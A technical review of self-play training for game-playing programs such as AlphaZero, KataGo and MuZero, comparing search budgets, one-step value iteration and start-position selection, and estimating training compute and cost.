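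Boige and colleagues trained a program with no tree search at all. Their method, approximate value iteration, uses a value network and no policy network. In each position, the program evaluates the position after each legal move and uses the best value for the player to move as the training target. In the earlier example, moves A, B and C had values of −0.2, +0.4 and 0, so the target would be 0.4, regardless of which move the program then played or who won. The program usually plays the move with the highest value, but 30% of the time it picks one at random.

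Each target looks only one move ahead, but once the network can accurately evaluate positions one move from a win, it can use those values to evaluate positions two moves away, and so on. If a table stored a separate value for every position, this procedure would solve a game of at most *h* moves in *h* rounds. Value iteration therefore builds up its lookahead gradually over training, while AlphaZero does much of its lookahead within each search.

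Exact solvers exist for Connect Four and 7 × 7 Hex, so the team could compare each program's values with the results of perfect play. They ran value iteration 20 times in each game. They also trained AlphaZero with 32, 64, 128, 256 and 512 simulations per move, five times at each setting. All versions used the same network body and trained on the same number of positions, with the same number of updates.

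Value iteration learned more accurate values than every version of AlphaZero in both games, and the gap grew during training. More simulations made AlphaZero's values more accurate, but still less accurate than value iteration's. All 20 runs in each game improved smoothly.

This measure of accuracy favors value iteration, which learns to predict the perfect-play value directly. AlphaZero learns to predict the results of its own games, in which both sides make mistakes and sometimes choose moves at random. If a position is a certain win with perfect play but AlphaZero wins it only 80% of the time and loses the rest, its best prediction is 0.6, which is 0.4 below the solver's value of 1. Matches are a fairer test, and the team played the final programs against each other, with AlphaZero searching 512 simulations per move and value iteration looking one move ahead.

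| | Connect Four | 7 × 7 Hex |
|---|---|---|
| Value iteration's score, from −1 to +1 | −0.09 ± 0.04 | +0.38 ± 0.09 |
| Its evaluations per move | Up to 7 | Up to 49 |
| AlphaZero's evaluations per move | 512 | 512 |
| Training time, value iteration | About 2 hours | About 20 hours |
| Training time, AlphaZero with 512 simulations | About 2 days | About 4 days |

Value iteration was slightly weaker in Connect Four, and in Hex, which has no draws, it won about 69% of the games. The training times come from different machines, so they are only a rough guide, but the network evaluation counts also suggest that value iteration needs much less computation. It learned from each position about four times, which takes about 16 evaluations. Including those used to choose the move, it needed at most 23 per position in Connect Four, compared with 528 for AlphaZero. In Hex it needed at most 65, so it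 could need more than the 48 that AlphaZero needs with its smallest search.

An independent AlphaZero program for Connect Four performed at a similar level, which makes it less likely that a badly built AlphaZero produced these results. The tuning was limited, though. The team tried three exploration constants for AlphaZero and three shares of random moves for value iteration, and the highest worked best in both cases. A still higher exploration constant might have made AlphaZero stronger.

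Othello and 9 × 9 Go are too large for an exact solver, so the team tested value iteration against MiniZero, a published AlphaZero-style program that ran 200 search simulations per move. Value iteration trained stably in all five runs on each game and kept improving, but it remained weaker than MiniZero. When the team replaced MiniZero's value network with the one trained by value iteration, MiniZero became stronger in both games with the same number of simulations. The two programs had the same network design but were trained differently, so this does not show which method learns values more efficiently. The combined player also still used a policy that MiniZero had learned from search, so its training still depended on search.

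### Why the results differ

The three experiments gave the program without full search different things to learn from, and they measured cost in different ways.

| | Expert Iteration | MuZero | Value iteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative to full search | Policy gradient | One-step lookahead with a learned model | One-step lookahead with exact rules |
| Value target | None | Rewards from play, plus later estimates | Best value one move ahead |
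| Largest game | 9 × 9 Hex | 9 × 9 Go | 9 × 9 Go |
| Basis of comparison | Network evaluations | Training steps | Positions and training updates |
| Search in the final test | None | Full version only | AlphaZero and MiniZero |

REINFORCE learned only from wins and losses. MuZero's One-Step version used lookahead to improve its policy, but it still learned its values from the rewards it collected during play. Value iteration used lookahead to improve the values, so each round could build on the last. This is probably the main reason one step of lookahead did so much better in Boige and colleagues' experiment than in Hamrick and colleagues'.

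It may also explain why picking the highest-valued move worked for value iteration but ruined MuZero's play. Value iteration uses this rule throughout training, so if the network overrates a position, the program plays toward it, examines the moves that follow and corrects the estimate. MuZero's training never tested its values this way. Boige and colleagues suggest another reason for value iteration's stability. In a two-player game, a position rated too high for one player is rated too low for the other, so an overestimate at one move becomes an underestimate at the move before. Errors may then partly cancel instead of building up, although the team has not tested this.

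Boige and colleagues' results fit the idea that search partly makes up for weak values. They removed the policy network and ran a minimax search with the values learned by AlphaZero and by value iteration. Deeper search improved both, but value iteration's values remained much better. The researchers also trained both programs on artificial games with known solutions. Value iteration learned better values in all of them, but in long games with few choices per move, AlphaZero's search made up much of the difference in move quality.

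However, search alone does not make up for weak values. Breadth-first search made MuZero's weak values more harmful, so the policy that guides the search also matters. AlphaZero learns that policy from earlier searches, and the MuZero experiment suggests that those searches improved it considerably. Searches help less if they only confirm the moves the network already rates highest, which Braun sees as a risk when they use very little compute. Search at play time was still needed even with better values, since value iteration lost to MiniZero in Othello and Go.

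In small games, one-step targets can train value estimates well with much less compute than tree search. The case for search is stronger when it supplies policy targets or chooses moves in games with many options. These findings don't settle whether AlphaZero's training needed search, because the balance between the two methods could change with the size of the game.

### Full-size chess and Go

No matched comparison of this kind appears to exist for full-size chess or 19 × 19 Go. Looking one move ahead would save less computation in Go than in chess, because Go has about 250 legal moves per position and chess about 35. Including one training pass over each position, it would take about 39 evaluations per position in chess and 254 in Go, compared with 804 for AlphaZero with its 800 simulations. The saving would be about twentyfold in chess but only threefold in Go, and it would disappear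 if the program needed proportionally more games.

A network can avoid this cost by predicting a value for every legal move in a single evaluation. Ota, Osa and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, trained such a network without search. Their policy target is proportional to

exp((*Q* + *β* log *P*) / (*α* + *β*))

where *Q* is the predicted value of a move and *P* its current probability. A larger *β* keeps the new policy closer to the old one, and a larger *α* keeps more moves in play. With *α* = 0.5 and *β* = 1, the policy for moves A, B and C would change from (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) to about (0.44, 0.41, 0.15). Move C gains probability here, whereas AlphaZero's ten-simulation search gave it none.

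These settings can decide whether learning is stable. In matching pennies, a guessing game in which self-play can cycle, the policies settled with *α* = 0.5 and *β* = 1 but kept cycling when the team lowered *α* to 0.3. The method trained up to four times as efficiently as existing methods on five board games: 9 × 9 Go, Hex, Othello, a small version of shogi, and chess on a 5 × 5 board. The small chess game has about 9.5 legal moves per position in random play, so it is a much easier test than full chess.

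Liu and Wang (2026), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay*, trained a program called QZero on the full 19 × 19 board without search or human games. After five months on seven graphics processors, it reached a level comparable to AlphaGo's. QZero learns from its own estimates of later positions, which are meaningless while the network is random, so the team first trained it on the final results of games. They also adjusted the network towards a slowly changing copy of itself to keep learning stable.

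QZero used one of its seven processors to play games and the other six to train the network, whereas AlphaZero used 5,000 TPUs to play and 64 to train. QZero learned to play full-size Go well without search in the training loop. But Liu and Wang did not train an AlphaZero program on the same seven processors, so we cannot tell which method would have learned faster.

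## Experiments on how much search to spend on each move

AlphaZero ran 800 simulations for every move in its training games. At that rate, a game of 80 moves takes about 64,000 network evaluations and yields 80 policy targets, but only one game result for learning values. With 100 simulations per move, the same computation would produce eight games, with 640 policy targets and eight results. However, a search of 100 simulations may produce a policy so close to the network's prior that the network learns little from it.

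Training the policy head benefits from long searches, while training the value head benefits from large numbers of games. AlphaGo's value network, for example, learned from games that a policy network had played without search. For the policy, informal tests in Go cited in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* suggest that the best number of simulations per move is not far from AlphaZero's 800.

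Longer searches can also make game results more informative, because both sides play better. That may be why longer searches improved AlphaZero's value estimates in the small games that Boige and colleagues studied, where every version trained on the same number of positions. With a fixed amount of computation, longer searches would produce fewer positions to learn from.

### Dividing a fixed budget

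Ota and colleagues tested that case. They trained ordinary AlphaZero on 9 × 9 Go with 2 to 64 simulations per move, using the same total number of simulations in each run, so the version with 64 simulations per move made about an eighth as many network updates as the one with eight. The table shows win rates against a fixed opponent.

| Simulations per move | 800 million in total | 1,600 million | 3,200 million | 4,800 million |
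|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8% | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| 4 | 61% | 75% | 85% | 85% |
| 8 | 69% | 79% | 85% | 86% |
| 16 | 57% | 80% | 88% | 89% |
| 32 | 34% | 60% | 78% | 83% |
| 64 | 15% | 34% | 59% | 72% |

Eight simulations per move worked best with the smallest of these budgets, and 16 worked best with the two largest. The version with 64 was still improving quickly at the end, so the best number might have risen again with a bigger budget. Training with two simulations per move never worked, a weakness that Gumbel AlphaZero's redesigned search addresses.

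For budgets of this size, training may work best without search. The team's method, which trains without search, reached 89% after 800 million evaluations, about a fifth of what AlphaZero needed. On the full 19 × 19 board, the team gave both methods the same training budget and gave AlphaZero the best of four search lengths, again 16 simulations. The method trained without search won every game of the match, in which both programs searched with 800 simulations per move. The scale was small, though, as all the team's main experiments together took about 2,000 GPU-hours.

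Wu, Guei and colleagues (2023), in *MiniZero*, measured the budget in hours instead. In 8 × 8 Othello, they compared AlphaZero at 200 simulations per move with Gumbel AlphaZero at 2 and 16. The 200-simulation version was the strongest after equal numbers of games, but after equal training time the 2-simulation version had caught up and the 16-simulation version was slightly behind. Cutting simulations from 200 to 2 made each round of training only 16 times faster, presumably because updating the network took as long as before.

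### KataGo's long and short searches

KataGo, an open-source Go program by David Wu, runs a full search on a random quarter of moves and a short one on the rest. It trains only on the positions that received a full search. Full searches were limited to 600 simulations and short ones to 100 at first, and these limits rose to 1,000 and 200 after the first two days. The short searches leave out the root noise because their main purpose is to bring the game to a sensible result.

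With the first pair of limits, the average move uses 0.25 × 600 + 0.75 × 100 = 225 simulations. Compared with a program that runs 600 on every move, KataGo finishes 2.7 times as many games with the same computation. It still collects two-thirds as many policy targets, all from full searches.

David Wu tested this and five other techniques by removing them one at a time in training runs of about two days. The Elo column gives each version's rating after the same amount of self-play computation. The last column shows how much longer that version took than the full program to reach that rating.

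| Technique removed | Elo | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,329 | 1.00 |
| Mixed search lengths | 1,242 | 1.37 |
| Forced simulations and target pruning | 1,276 | 1.25 |
| Global pooling | 1,153 | 1.60 |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | 1,255 | 1.30 |
| Predicting territory and score | 1,139 | 1.65 |
| Go-specific inputs and shortcuts | 1,168 | 1.55 |

The mixture beat fixed limits of 100, 150, 200, 250 and 600 simulations, which is good evidence that no single limit works well for both heads. In an informal test, the run with 600 simulations produced so little data that the network seriously overfitted until David Wu doubled the range of past positions it trained on.

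KataGo uses forced simulations to keep the search from abandoning good moves too early. If a root move has received any simulations, KataGo gives it at least √(2*PN*), where *P* is its prior after noise and *N* is the number of simulations so far. A move with a prior of 2% gets about five out of 600, enough to reconsider it if its first evaluation was poor. Before training, KataGo subtracts the simulations that PUCT would not have made on its own, so that the network doesn't learn to copy the exploration.

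Global pooling, which gives each part of the network averages and maxima from the whole board, is unrelated to search. The largest gain came from predicting territory and score, which also eases the shortage of value data. Unlike a chess result, a Go result can be broken down by point, so each game supplies a label for all 361 points of the board as well as the result, and the network can learn which area it misjudged.

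### What the fifty-fold saving measures

KataGo overtook ELF OpenGo after 19 days on about 27 GPUs, or 1.4 GPU-years. ELF OpenGo had used about 74 GPU-years on the same type of GPU. To allow for differences in engineering, David Wu also compared the computation used in self-play, multiplying the number of network evaluations by a rough measure of the computation each one required (the number of blocks times the square of the number of channels, or features per point). He estimated ELF OpenGo's evaluations from its average game length and its 1,600 simulations per move, less 20% for repeated positions. By this measure, too, ELF OpenGo used about 50 times as much computation as KataGo. KataGo won 239 of 400 games against ELF OpenGo when both used 1,600 simulations per move.

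The six slowdown factors multiply to only 9.1. David Wu suspects that this is too low, because several techniques were still becoming more important when the short runs ended. He attributes part of the remaining gap to infrastructure and implementation. The short runs also left two differences from ELF OpenGo untested, since none used close to 1,600 simulations per move and all kept KataGo's practice of starting with a small network. By this measure, evaluating a position with that network takes about a 24th as much compute as with the final one. Mixing long and short searches made training 1.37 times as fast, which is useful but only a small part of a fifty-fold saving.

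### The same idea in chess

Braun tried the scheme in chess, with 600 simulations on a quarter of moves and 150 on the rest. The short searches took up 42.9% of the nominal search work but supplied no main training targets. KataGo's short searches at first used a third of its simulations, which is not much less. Braun argues that short searches helped less in chess than in Go. Go games are long, so each result takes a lot of computation, and using short searches for most moves produces many more results. Chess games are shorter, their positions are often clearer, and Braun's network was already learning values well.

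The scheme also used the hardware badly. Braun's program evaluates positions from many games together, up to 320 at a time. Once the short searches had finished, only games still running a full search had positions to evaluate. In a test with 512 games, about 128 remained, and they filled an average of 86 of the 320 places. Letting each search examine four positions at once raised that average to about 268 and sped up the search by roughly 20%. But each of those four simulations starts without the results of the others, and Braun estimated elsewhere that every doubling of such parallel work lowers playing strength by 6.4 ± 4.7 Elo.

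Braun reports no match between players trained with and without the mixture, so the case against it in chess is based on these drawbacks, not on a measured loss of strength. The final program uses the same search limit for every recorded move, and that limit rose in stages from 300 to 600 simulations during the reported run.

### Letting the position decide

Choosing a quarter of moves at random is crude, because some positions need more search than others. Braun tried three ways of adapting the search to the position. The simplest was to stop once the leading move looked impossible to overtake. This could have saved 6.4% of all simulations, by an optimistic estimate from finished searches. But a wider study found that the spread of visits was a poor guide to when to stop. Extra search helped little when visits were very spread out or the position was already decided. It helped most when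 visits were moderately concentrated but the choice was still contested, and simple thresholds tended to stop the search in those positions. Braun dropped the stopping rule without testing it in training.

Next, Braun trained part of the network to predict how far the policy from a search of a given length would differ from that of a deep search. The program then gave more simulations to positions where it predicted they would bring the two policies closer. The resulting training targets were about as close to the deep search's policy as those from uniform searches 18% longer, and the method used 3% less computation than normal. But in repeated attempts, players trained with this method were 60 to 100 Elo weaker than players trained without it.

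Agreement with a deep search turned out to be a poor measure of how much the network learns from a target. Suppose the prior for three moves is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and a deep search would give (0.62, 0.29, 0.09). A short search that returns the prior unchanged agrees almost perfectly with the deep search, but the network learns nothing from it. If the deep search would instead give (0.1, 0.85, 0.05) and a short search from the same prior gives (0.3, 0.6, 0.1), the agreement is much worse, but training on that target moves the network much closer to the deep search's result.

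More than a third of positions received only about 36% of the normal search on average, and almost 9% received an eighth. Braun suggests that the targets from these shallow searches mostly repeated the network's existing predictions, although they had full weight in training. They could also have done harm, because Braun's program trains on stored positions that are up to about two hours old on average, and training on a target that copies an old prior moves a newer network back towards that prior. The shallow searches also chose moves in the games, which may have made the results less reliable. The experiments do not separate these effects.

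For 70% of its draws, the method that Braun kept for choosing training positions favors positions where the search changed the network's policy most. The other 30% are uniform, because a large change can also come from noise.

Braun's last scheme monitored each search as it ran to determine when to stop it. Its most aggressive setting skipped about 14% of simulations but made rounds of training only about 3% faster. The program was already playing games while it trained the network, so much of the skipped search had not been delaying training. Any change in playing strength was within the margin of error, about 10 Elo.

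### Choosing where games start

A program can also get more game results from the same computation by starting some games in the middle. Trudeau and Bowling (2023), in *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*, did this with Go-Exploit, a method that keeps an archive of positions from earlier games or search trees and starts many self-play games from a randomly chosen position in it. These games are shorter, so Go-Exploit finished more than 323 games per round of training in Connect Four, compared with AlphaZero's 147, and more than 147 in 9 × 9 Go, compared with 75. It also reached a greater variety of late positions, which AlphaZero reaches only by playing whole games with little randomness after the opening.

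The team trained ordinary AlphaZero and four versions of Go-Exploit 30 times each. In Connect Four, the Go-Exploit versions scored 59–64% against AlphaZero at the end of training. In Go, they scored 75–80% a third of the way through training and 64–67% at the end, so their lead shrank from roughly 190–235 Elo to 100–125. They also predicted values more accurately in complete Go games from the opening position, even though AlphaZero had trained only on such games. Their mean squared error was 0.21–0.24, compared with 0.29 for AlphaZero.

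These comparisons count rounds of training rather than computation, so they leave out the extra games that two of the versions play to fill the archive with positions from search trees. The two versions that store positions from actual games don't need these extra games, and they did about as well in Go.

Go-Exploit treats all archived positions alike, including those the program already plays perfectly. Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero*, start games from positions the program has misjudged. They define a position's regret as the squared difference between the search's value and the final result, averaged over that position and all later ones in the game. Suppose a player loses, which counts as −1, and the search gave that player values of 0.8, 0.6, −0.2 and −0.9 in the last four positions. The squared errors are 3.24,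 2.56, 0.64 and 0.01, so the first of these positions has a regret of about 1.6 and the third about 0.3.

Positions that appear only in a search tree have no game result, so the team trained an extra output of the network to rank positions by regret. The program keeps 100 high-regret positions and starts half its games from them. A position with 20% more regret than another is about six times as likely to be chosen. The program updates a position's regret after each replay.

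| Game | Lead over AlphaZero | Lead over Go-Exploit |
|---|---|---|
| 9 × 9 Go | 76 Elo | 96 Elo |
| 10 × 10 Othello | 70 Elo | 50 Elo |
| 11 × 11 Hex | 84 Elo | 122 Elo |

Go-Exploit finished below AlphaZero in Go and Hex by these ratings, which come from matches against an AlphaZero opponent. Against established programs from other groups, it scored slightly higher than AlphaZero in all three games, and the regret-guided version scored highest. Choosing positions by regret therefore helped against both kinds of opponent, but it is doubtful that random restarts help late in training. Each game had only two runs, and the extra outputs made each round 25% slower with the small networks used here.

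Tsai and colleagues also continued training a strong 9 × 9 Go network that already won 69.3% of its games against KataGo. After 40 more rounds, its win rate was 70.2% with ordinary AlphaZero, 69.2% with Go-Exploit and 78.2% with the regret-guided version. With this larger network, the extra outputs added only about 3% to the time.

The average regret of stored positions in Go fell from 0.655 when they entered the collection to 0.296 when they left, which the team takes as evidence that the program corrects its mistakes. The gains in playing strength are better evidence, because part of the fall in regret would happen even if the program corrected nothing. A position can enter the collection because of one unlucky game, and its next result will then usually look more normal.

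### Saving search for later in training

Wu and colleagues tested how to distribute a fixed number of simulations over the course of training. The ordinary version of Gumbel AlphaZero used 16 simulations per move in all 300 rounds. The other version used two per move for the first 135 rounds, then gradually more, reaching 200 for the last ten. Both versions played 2,000 games per round and used the same average number of simulations per move.

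In 9 × 9 Go and 8 × 8 Othello, the increasing schedule ended with the stronger player but was behind for about 90% of the training steps. In Othello, it gained 276 Elo in the last sixth of training, around the time its searches exceeded 16 simulations. Wu and colleagues' explanation is that the network's evaluations are so inaccurate early in training that planning with them can make decisions worse, so simulations run then are largely wasted. The result also depends on knowing in advance when training will end, because stopping the run at 80% would have left the increasing schedule with the weaker player.

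### What carries over from game to game

The board-game experiments broadly support lengthening searches as the network improves. In Ota and colleagues' experiments, the best number of simulations per move rose with the budget, and MiniZero's players benefited from an increase late in training. KataGo and Braun's program also raise their search limits during training, but neither project tested the effect of this separately. Specific simulation counts do not transfer between projects, even for the same game. On the 19 × 19 board, Ota and colleagues got their best results with 16 simulations per move, while KataGo averaged 225 and later 400. KataGo's run took about 12,000 GPU-hours, six times as many as all of Ota and colleagues' main experiments combined.

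The effect of game length is less clear than Braun's explanation suggests. Connect Four games last at most 42 moves, yet Trudeau and Bowling found that Go-Exploit learned the game faster when they added KataGo's mixture of long and short searches. The mixture may suit chess poorly because the values of chess positions are easier to learn, or partly because of the half-empty batches, which a different program could avoid.

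The number of legal moves also seems to matter. In Othello, where a player typically has about ten legal moves, Gumbel AlphaZero became as strong with two simulations per move as with 16 over the same number of training games. In 9 × 9 Go, which has many more legal moves, it learned faster with 16 simulations, but by the end of training it was nearly as strong with two.

This pattern did not hold for Atari games. Across 57 of them, MiniZero's increasing schedule, used with Gumbel MuZero, averaged 360% of human performance, compared with 396% for a constant 18 simulations, and it did better in only 25 games. In some games, more search led to worse play throughout. In the shooting game Phoenix, a program trained with 50 simulations learned to stay at the left edge of the screen, out of the boss's line of fire, where it survived for a long time but scored little. A program trained with two simulations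 kept moving towards the boss by mistake and died sooner, but it learned to score more by attacking.

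## Compute accounts: what training cost

Search took more than 99% of the network computation in training AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, and learning from the games took the rest. DeepMind published the numbers of games, simulations and training steps, so this share can be checked. Converting the totals into operations or money is harder, and published estimates differ widely.

### Counting network evaluations

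AlphaGo Zero's three-day run played 4.9 million games with 1,600 simulations per move. If games averaged 200 moves, self-play took about 1.57 trillion simulations. The network trained for 700,000 steps on batches of 2,048 positions, or 1.43 billion positions. Self-play therefore ran about 1,100 simulations for each position used in training.

The gap in computation is smaller than this ratio, because learning from a position takes about as much computation as four network evaluations, while a simulation takes at most one. AlphaGo Zero also kept part of its search tree after each move, so some of the 1,600 simulations may have been left over from the previous search. Silver and colleagues do not report how many. If half were, self-play would still have taken 784 billion evaluations and learning 5.7 billion, a ratio of 137 to 1. At that rate, learning would have needed as much computation as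 self-play only if games lasted fewer than two moves.

AlphaGo Zero's test matches, which AlphaZero later dropped, also took more compute than learning. AlphaGo Zero tested each of about 700 saved networks in 400 games, for a total of about 280,000 games. Under the same assumptions about game length and tree reuse, these games took 45 to 90 billion evaluations.

AlphaZero's chess run gives a similar result. If its 44 million games averaged 80 moves, they took 2.8 trillion simulations, which used about 245 times as much compute as learning.

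Programmers who wanted to reproduce AlphaGo Zero soon noticed this imbalance. In *Zero performance*, a discussion on a computer Go mailing list, one participant counted training time as zero because training could run in parallel and generating the games took much longer. Another suggested about 10 seconds per move for the 29 million games of the 40-day run. At that rate, with 200 moves per game, one machine would need more than 1,800 years to generate the games.

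The ratio of search compute to learning compute was much lower in Braun's chess program, which played 3.25 million games and trained on 836.6 million positions, counting repeats. Braun estimates that the program ran about 100 billion simulations, based on 209 million stored positions and an assumed 500 new simulations for each. Those simulations would have taken about 30 times as much compute as learning. The ratio was lower because the searches were shorter than AlphaZero's and the program learned from each position about four times.

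Training took a larger share of the time than of the computation. At the median speeds Braun reports, the training steps took about 17 of the run's 60 hours, although half the self-play processes kept running meanwhile. The program used faster, less precise arithmetic for evaluating positions than for training, so a training pass took much longer than four evaluations.

### AlphaZero's processors

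Google designed its TPUs for the matrix multiplications that make up most of a neural network's computation. The first generation could only run trained networks, using 8-bit integers. The second generation could also train them. AlphaZero used 5,000 first-generation TPUs to play games and 16 second-generation TPUs to train the network.

| Game | Duration | TPU-hours for self-play | TPU-hours for training |
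|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 9 hours | 45,000 | 144 |
| Shogi | 12 hours | 60,000 | 192 |
| Go | 13 days | 1,560,000 | 4,992 |

Silver and colleagues compare a first-generation TPU's speed at running a network to that of a Titan V, a high-end graphics processor (GPU) of the time. In the chess forum thread *Google's AlphaGo team has been working on chess*, Joost Buijs instead used Google's comparison with an ordinary server processor. If a TPU is about 35 times as fast, the chess run would have taken one such processor about 180 years.

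The 2017 paper lists 64 second-generation TPUs for training instead of 16. Both figures may describe the same hardware, because Google put four of these chips on each board, so 16 boards would hold 64. DeepMind has not confirmed this. The difference hardly affects the total, since even 64 TPUs would account for only 576 TPU-hours of the chess run.

The papers differ more on Go. Silver and colleagues reported a 34-hour run in 2017, while the final paper reports 13 days, both with 700,000 training steps of the same size. If 5,000 TPUs played games throughout both runs, the later one used about nine times as much self-play computation per step. The number of training steps is therefore a poor measure of computation. The earlier version won 60 of 100 games against the three-day AlphaGo Zero and the later one won 61%, at different time controls, so the extra computation brought no clear gain in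 this comparison.

In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, David Wu estimates that AlphaZero's Go run took about 41 TPU-years. That corresponds to 5,000 TPUs running for three days. Running the same number of TPUs for 13 days would take 178 TPU-years.

The 2017 paper's figures also suggest that each training search used one TPU. In chess training, 800 simulations took 40 milliseconds, which is 20,000 per second. In matches, AlphaZero searched 80,000 positions per second on four TPUs, which is also 20,000 per TPU. The shogi figures agree in the same way, at 10,000 per second. At the chess speed, 5,000 TPUs could play 44 million games in nine hours if the games averaged about 92 moves, which is a plausible length.

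### Estimates in operations

Chips differ in speed, so researchers often compare training runs by counting additions and multiplications. A convolutional network applies each weight once at every point on the board, which takes one multiplication and one addition. The 19 residual blocks in AlphaZero's network contain 38 convolutions, each with 256 × 256 × 9 weights, for a total of about 22.4 million. One evaluation therefore takes about 2.9 billion operations on a chessboard's 64 squares and 16 billion on a Go board's 361 points. The table applies this method to three runs, using the same game lengths as before and not adjusting for tree reuse.

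| Run | Operations in self-play | Operations in learning |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, 3 days | 2.5 × 10^22 | 9 × 10^19 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | 3.1 × 10^23 | 8 × 10^20 |
| AlphaZero, chess | 8 × 10^21 | 3 × 10^19 |

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the compute used to train AI systems, lists AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master as the first models trained with more than 10^23 operations. That fits the estimate for AlphaGo Zero's 40-day run.

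Epoch AI lists AlphaZero at only 1.1 × 10^20 operations, about a 70th of the self-play estimate for chess alone. That is much closer to the compute used for learning, about 3 × 10^19 operations in chess and 2 × 10^20 in Go. The entry probably leaves out self-play, even though its count of 5,064 processors includes the 5,000 TPUs that only played games. Ordinary uncertainty is unlikely to explain the gap, because the widest margin Epoch AI gives for its estimates is a factor of 30. The first-generation TPUs' 8-bit operations don't explain it either, because the database counts whole-number operations for some older models, according to Epoch AI's *Estimation*.

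OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (2018) found that the computation used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold between those two systems. AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, learned from existing photographs, while AlphaGo Zero had to generate its own data. By the estimates above, learning from that data took less than 0.3% of the 40-day run's computation. If only that learning were counted, the increase would be less than a thousandfold.

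The number of operations does not reliably predict speed either. In one of Braun's tests, widening a network from 128 to 136 channels increased the arithmetic by about 13% but cut the number of positions evaluated per second by 42%.

### Estimates in money

DeepMind did not publish how many TPUs played AlphaGo Zero's training games. A blog post, *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* (2018), estimates the number from other figures. At 211 moves per game and 0.4 seconds per move, 4.9 million games take about 414 million seconds, so playing them in 72 hours requires 1,595 machines. The post assumes four TPUs per machine and a price of $6.50 per TPU-hour, Google's rental rate in March 2018, which puts the three-day run at $3.0 million. For the 40-day run, the post doubles the time per move because the network was twice as deep, and gets $35.4 million.

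AlphaGo Zero probably used fewer than four TPUs per search in training. Its training searches ran at 4,000 simulations per second, the same speed as AlphaZero's in Go, and its three-day run used a network the same size as AlphaZero's. If AlphaZero used one TPU per search, AlphaGo Zero probably did too. The four-TPU machine described in the paper was used to play matches.

The price may also be too high. AI Impacts' *2018 price of performance by Tensor Processing Units* (2018) quotes Google's description of the unit that customers rented for $6.50 an hour, which had four chips. One chip would then cost about $1.63 an hour.

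| Assumptions | 3-day run | 40-day run |
|---|---|---|
| Four TPUs per search, $6.50 each per hour | $3.0 million | $35.4 million |
| One TPU per search, $6.50 per hour | $0.75 million | $8.8 million |
| One TPU per search, $1.63 per hour | $0.19 million | $2.2 million |

At the same two prices, AlphaZero's self-play would cost about $73,000 or $290,000 for chess, and $2.5 million or $10 million for Go. All these figures are rough because the prices are for second-generation chips, and Google never rented out the first generation.

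None of these figures is what DeepMind paid. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* points out that Google may pay less per hour for its own chips than its customers do, but that it also paid to develop them. Estimates of this kind usually cover only the final training run and leave out salaries, failed attempts and preliminary experiments.

### Later training budgets

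| Program | Game | Hardware | Duration | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Go | 5,000 TPUs | 13 days | 1,560,000 |
| ELF OpenGo | Go | 2,000 GPUs | 13–14 days | 650,000 |
| KataGo | Go | About 27 GPUs | 19 days | 12,000 |
| AlphaZero | Chess | 5,000 TPUs | 9 hours | 45,000 |
| Braun's program | Chess | 8 GPUs | 2.5 days | 480 |

ELF OpenGo and KataGo both used Nvidia V100 GPUs, and KataGo ended up stronger, so their chip-hours can be compared. The other comparisons involve different chips and programs of different strength. In particular, Braun's program has not played AlphaZero, so the table does not show that 480 GPU-hours is enough to reach AlphaZero's level.

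Leela Zero has no comparable total, because volunteers ran it on their own computers over several years. David Wu estimated its self-play computation with the same method as for ELF OpenGo, filling in periods whose data was no longer available. By this estimate, KataGo was about ten times as efficient as Leela Zero. The comparison could be off in either direction, because bugs slowed the first 10–15% of Leela Zero's run, while the estimate leaves out the computation behind the ELF OpenGo games used in its training.

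Braun's program used about 1/94 as many chip-hours as AlphaZero's chess run. It ran about 1/28 as many simulations, and its final network had 6.3 million weights, less than a third as many as AlphaZero's. Together, these two reductions give a factor of almost 100, so they could explain nearly all of the difference even without better chips. This estimate is rough because Braun's program began with an even smaller network.

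Renting Braun's eight consumer GPUs (RTX 4070 SUPER) cost $0.72 an hour, or $43.20 for the run. Like the estimates for AlphaGo Zero, this figure leaves out the cost of the experiments that led to the final design.

### Batching across games

Search would take far longer if the GPU evaluated positions one at a time. A GPU has a fixed overhead for each job and can process hundreds of positions in parallel, so a single position leaves most of it idle. The simplest way to use more of its capacity is to play many games at once and evaluate one position from each in the same job. Searches in different games do not affect each other, so this makes search faster without making it worse.

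Braun's program runs 32 self-play processes with 512 games each, or 16,384 games at a time. While a GPU evaluates one batch, the CPUs choose moves and prepare positions in other games, and they can easily become the bottleneck. Braun reduced the work needed to send each batch to the GPU, which raised the average batch from 141 positions to 222 and made search 20.5% faster. With only 24 CPU cores available, the same change more than doubled the speed, because the GPUs had been waiting for positions.

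Search slows if the GPU has to wait between batches, even large ones. When Braun cut the number of self-play processes per GPU from four to two, search slowed by 39% even though the batches were full.

### Several simulations in one tree

When there are too few games to fill a batch, a program can run several simulations in the same tree at once, but each simulation then starts without the others' results. Braun measured the resulting loss in playing strength by having the same network play a fixed opponent, with 1,000 simulations per move.

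| Simulations at once | Elo | Time for the match |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,823 | 18.1–18.5 minutes |
| 4 | 2,804 | 3.4–3.8 minutes |
| 16 | 2,778 | 1.3–1.8 minutes |

Running 16 simulations at once made the match about 11 times as fast, with an apparent loss of 45 Elo, which is within the margin of error. With only 100 simulations per move, the same setting reduced playing strength by about 235 Elo. A long search can correct poorly chosen paths, but a search of 100 simulations, run 16 at a time, has only about six rounds to use earlier results. This method therefore suits long searches in matches better than short ones in training, where other games can usually fill the batch.

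### Reusing evaluations

Storing evaluations and reusing them when a position recurs could also save work, but in Braun's chess program the store supplied fewer than 1% of the evaluations requested, and games ran slightly faster without it. Different move orders often lead to the same arrangement of pieces, but the positions may differ in castling rights, repetitions or the count towards the fifty-move draw rule. The network needs this information, so it has to evaluate these positions separately.

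### Low-precision arithmetic

Chips can multiply numbers faster when the numbers are stored with fewer bits. Networks usually train with 16 or 32 bits per number, and quantisation converts a network's numbers to a smaller format, such as 8-bit whole numbers. Eight bits can represent only 256 different values, so the conversion has to round.

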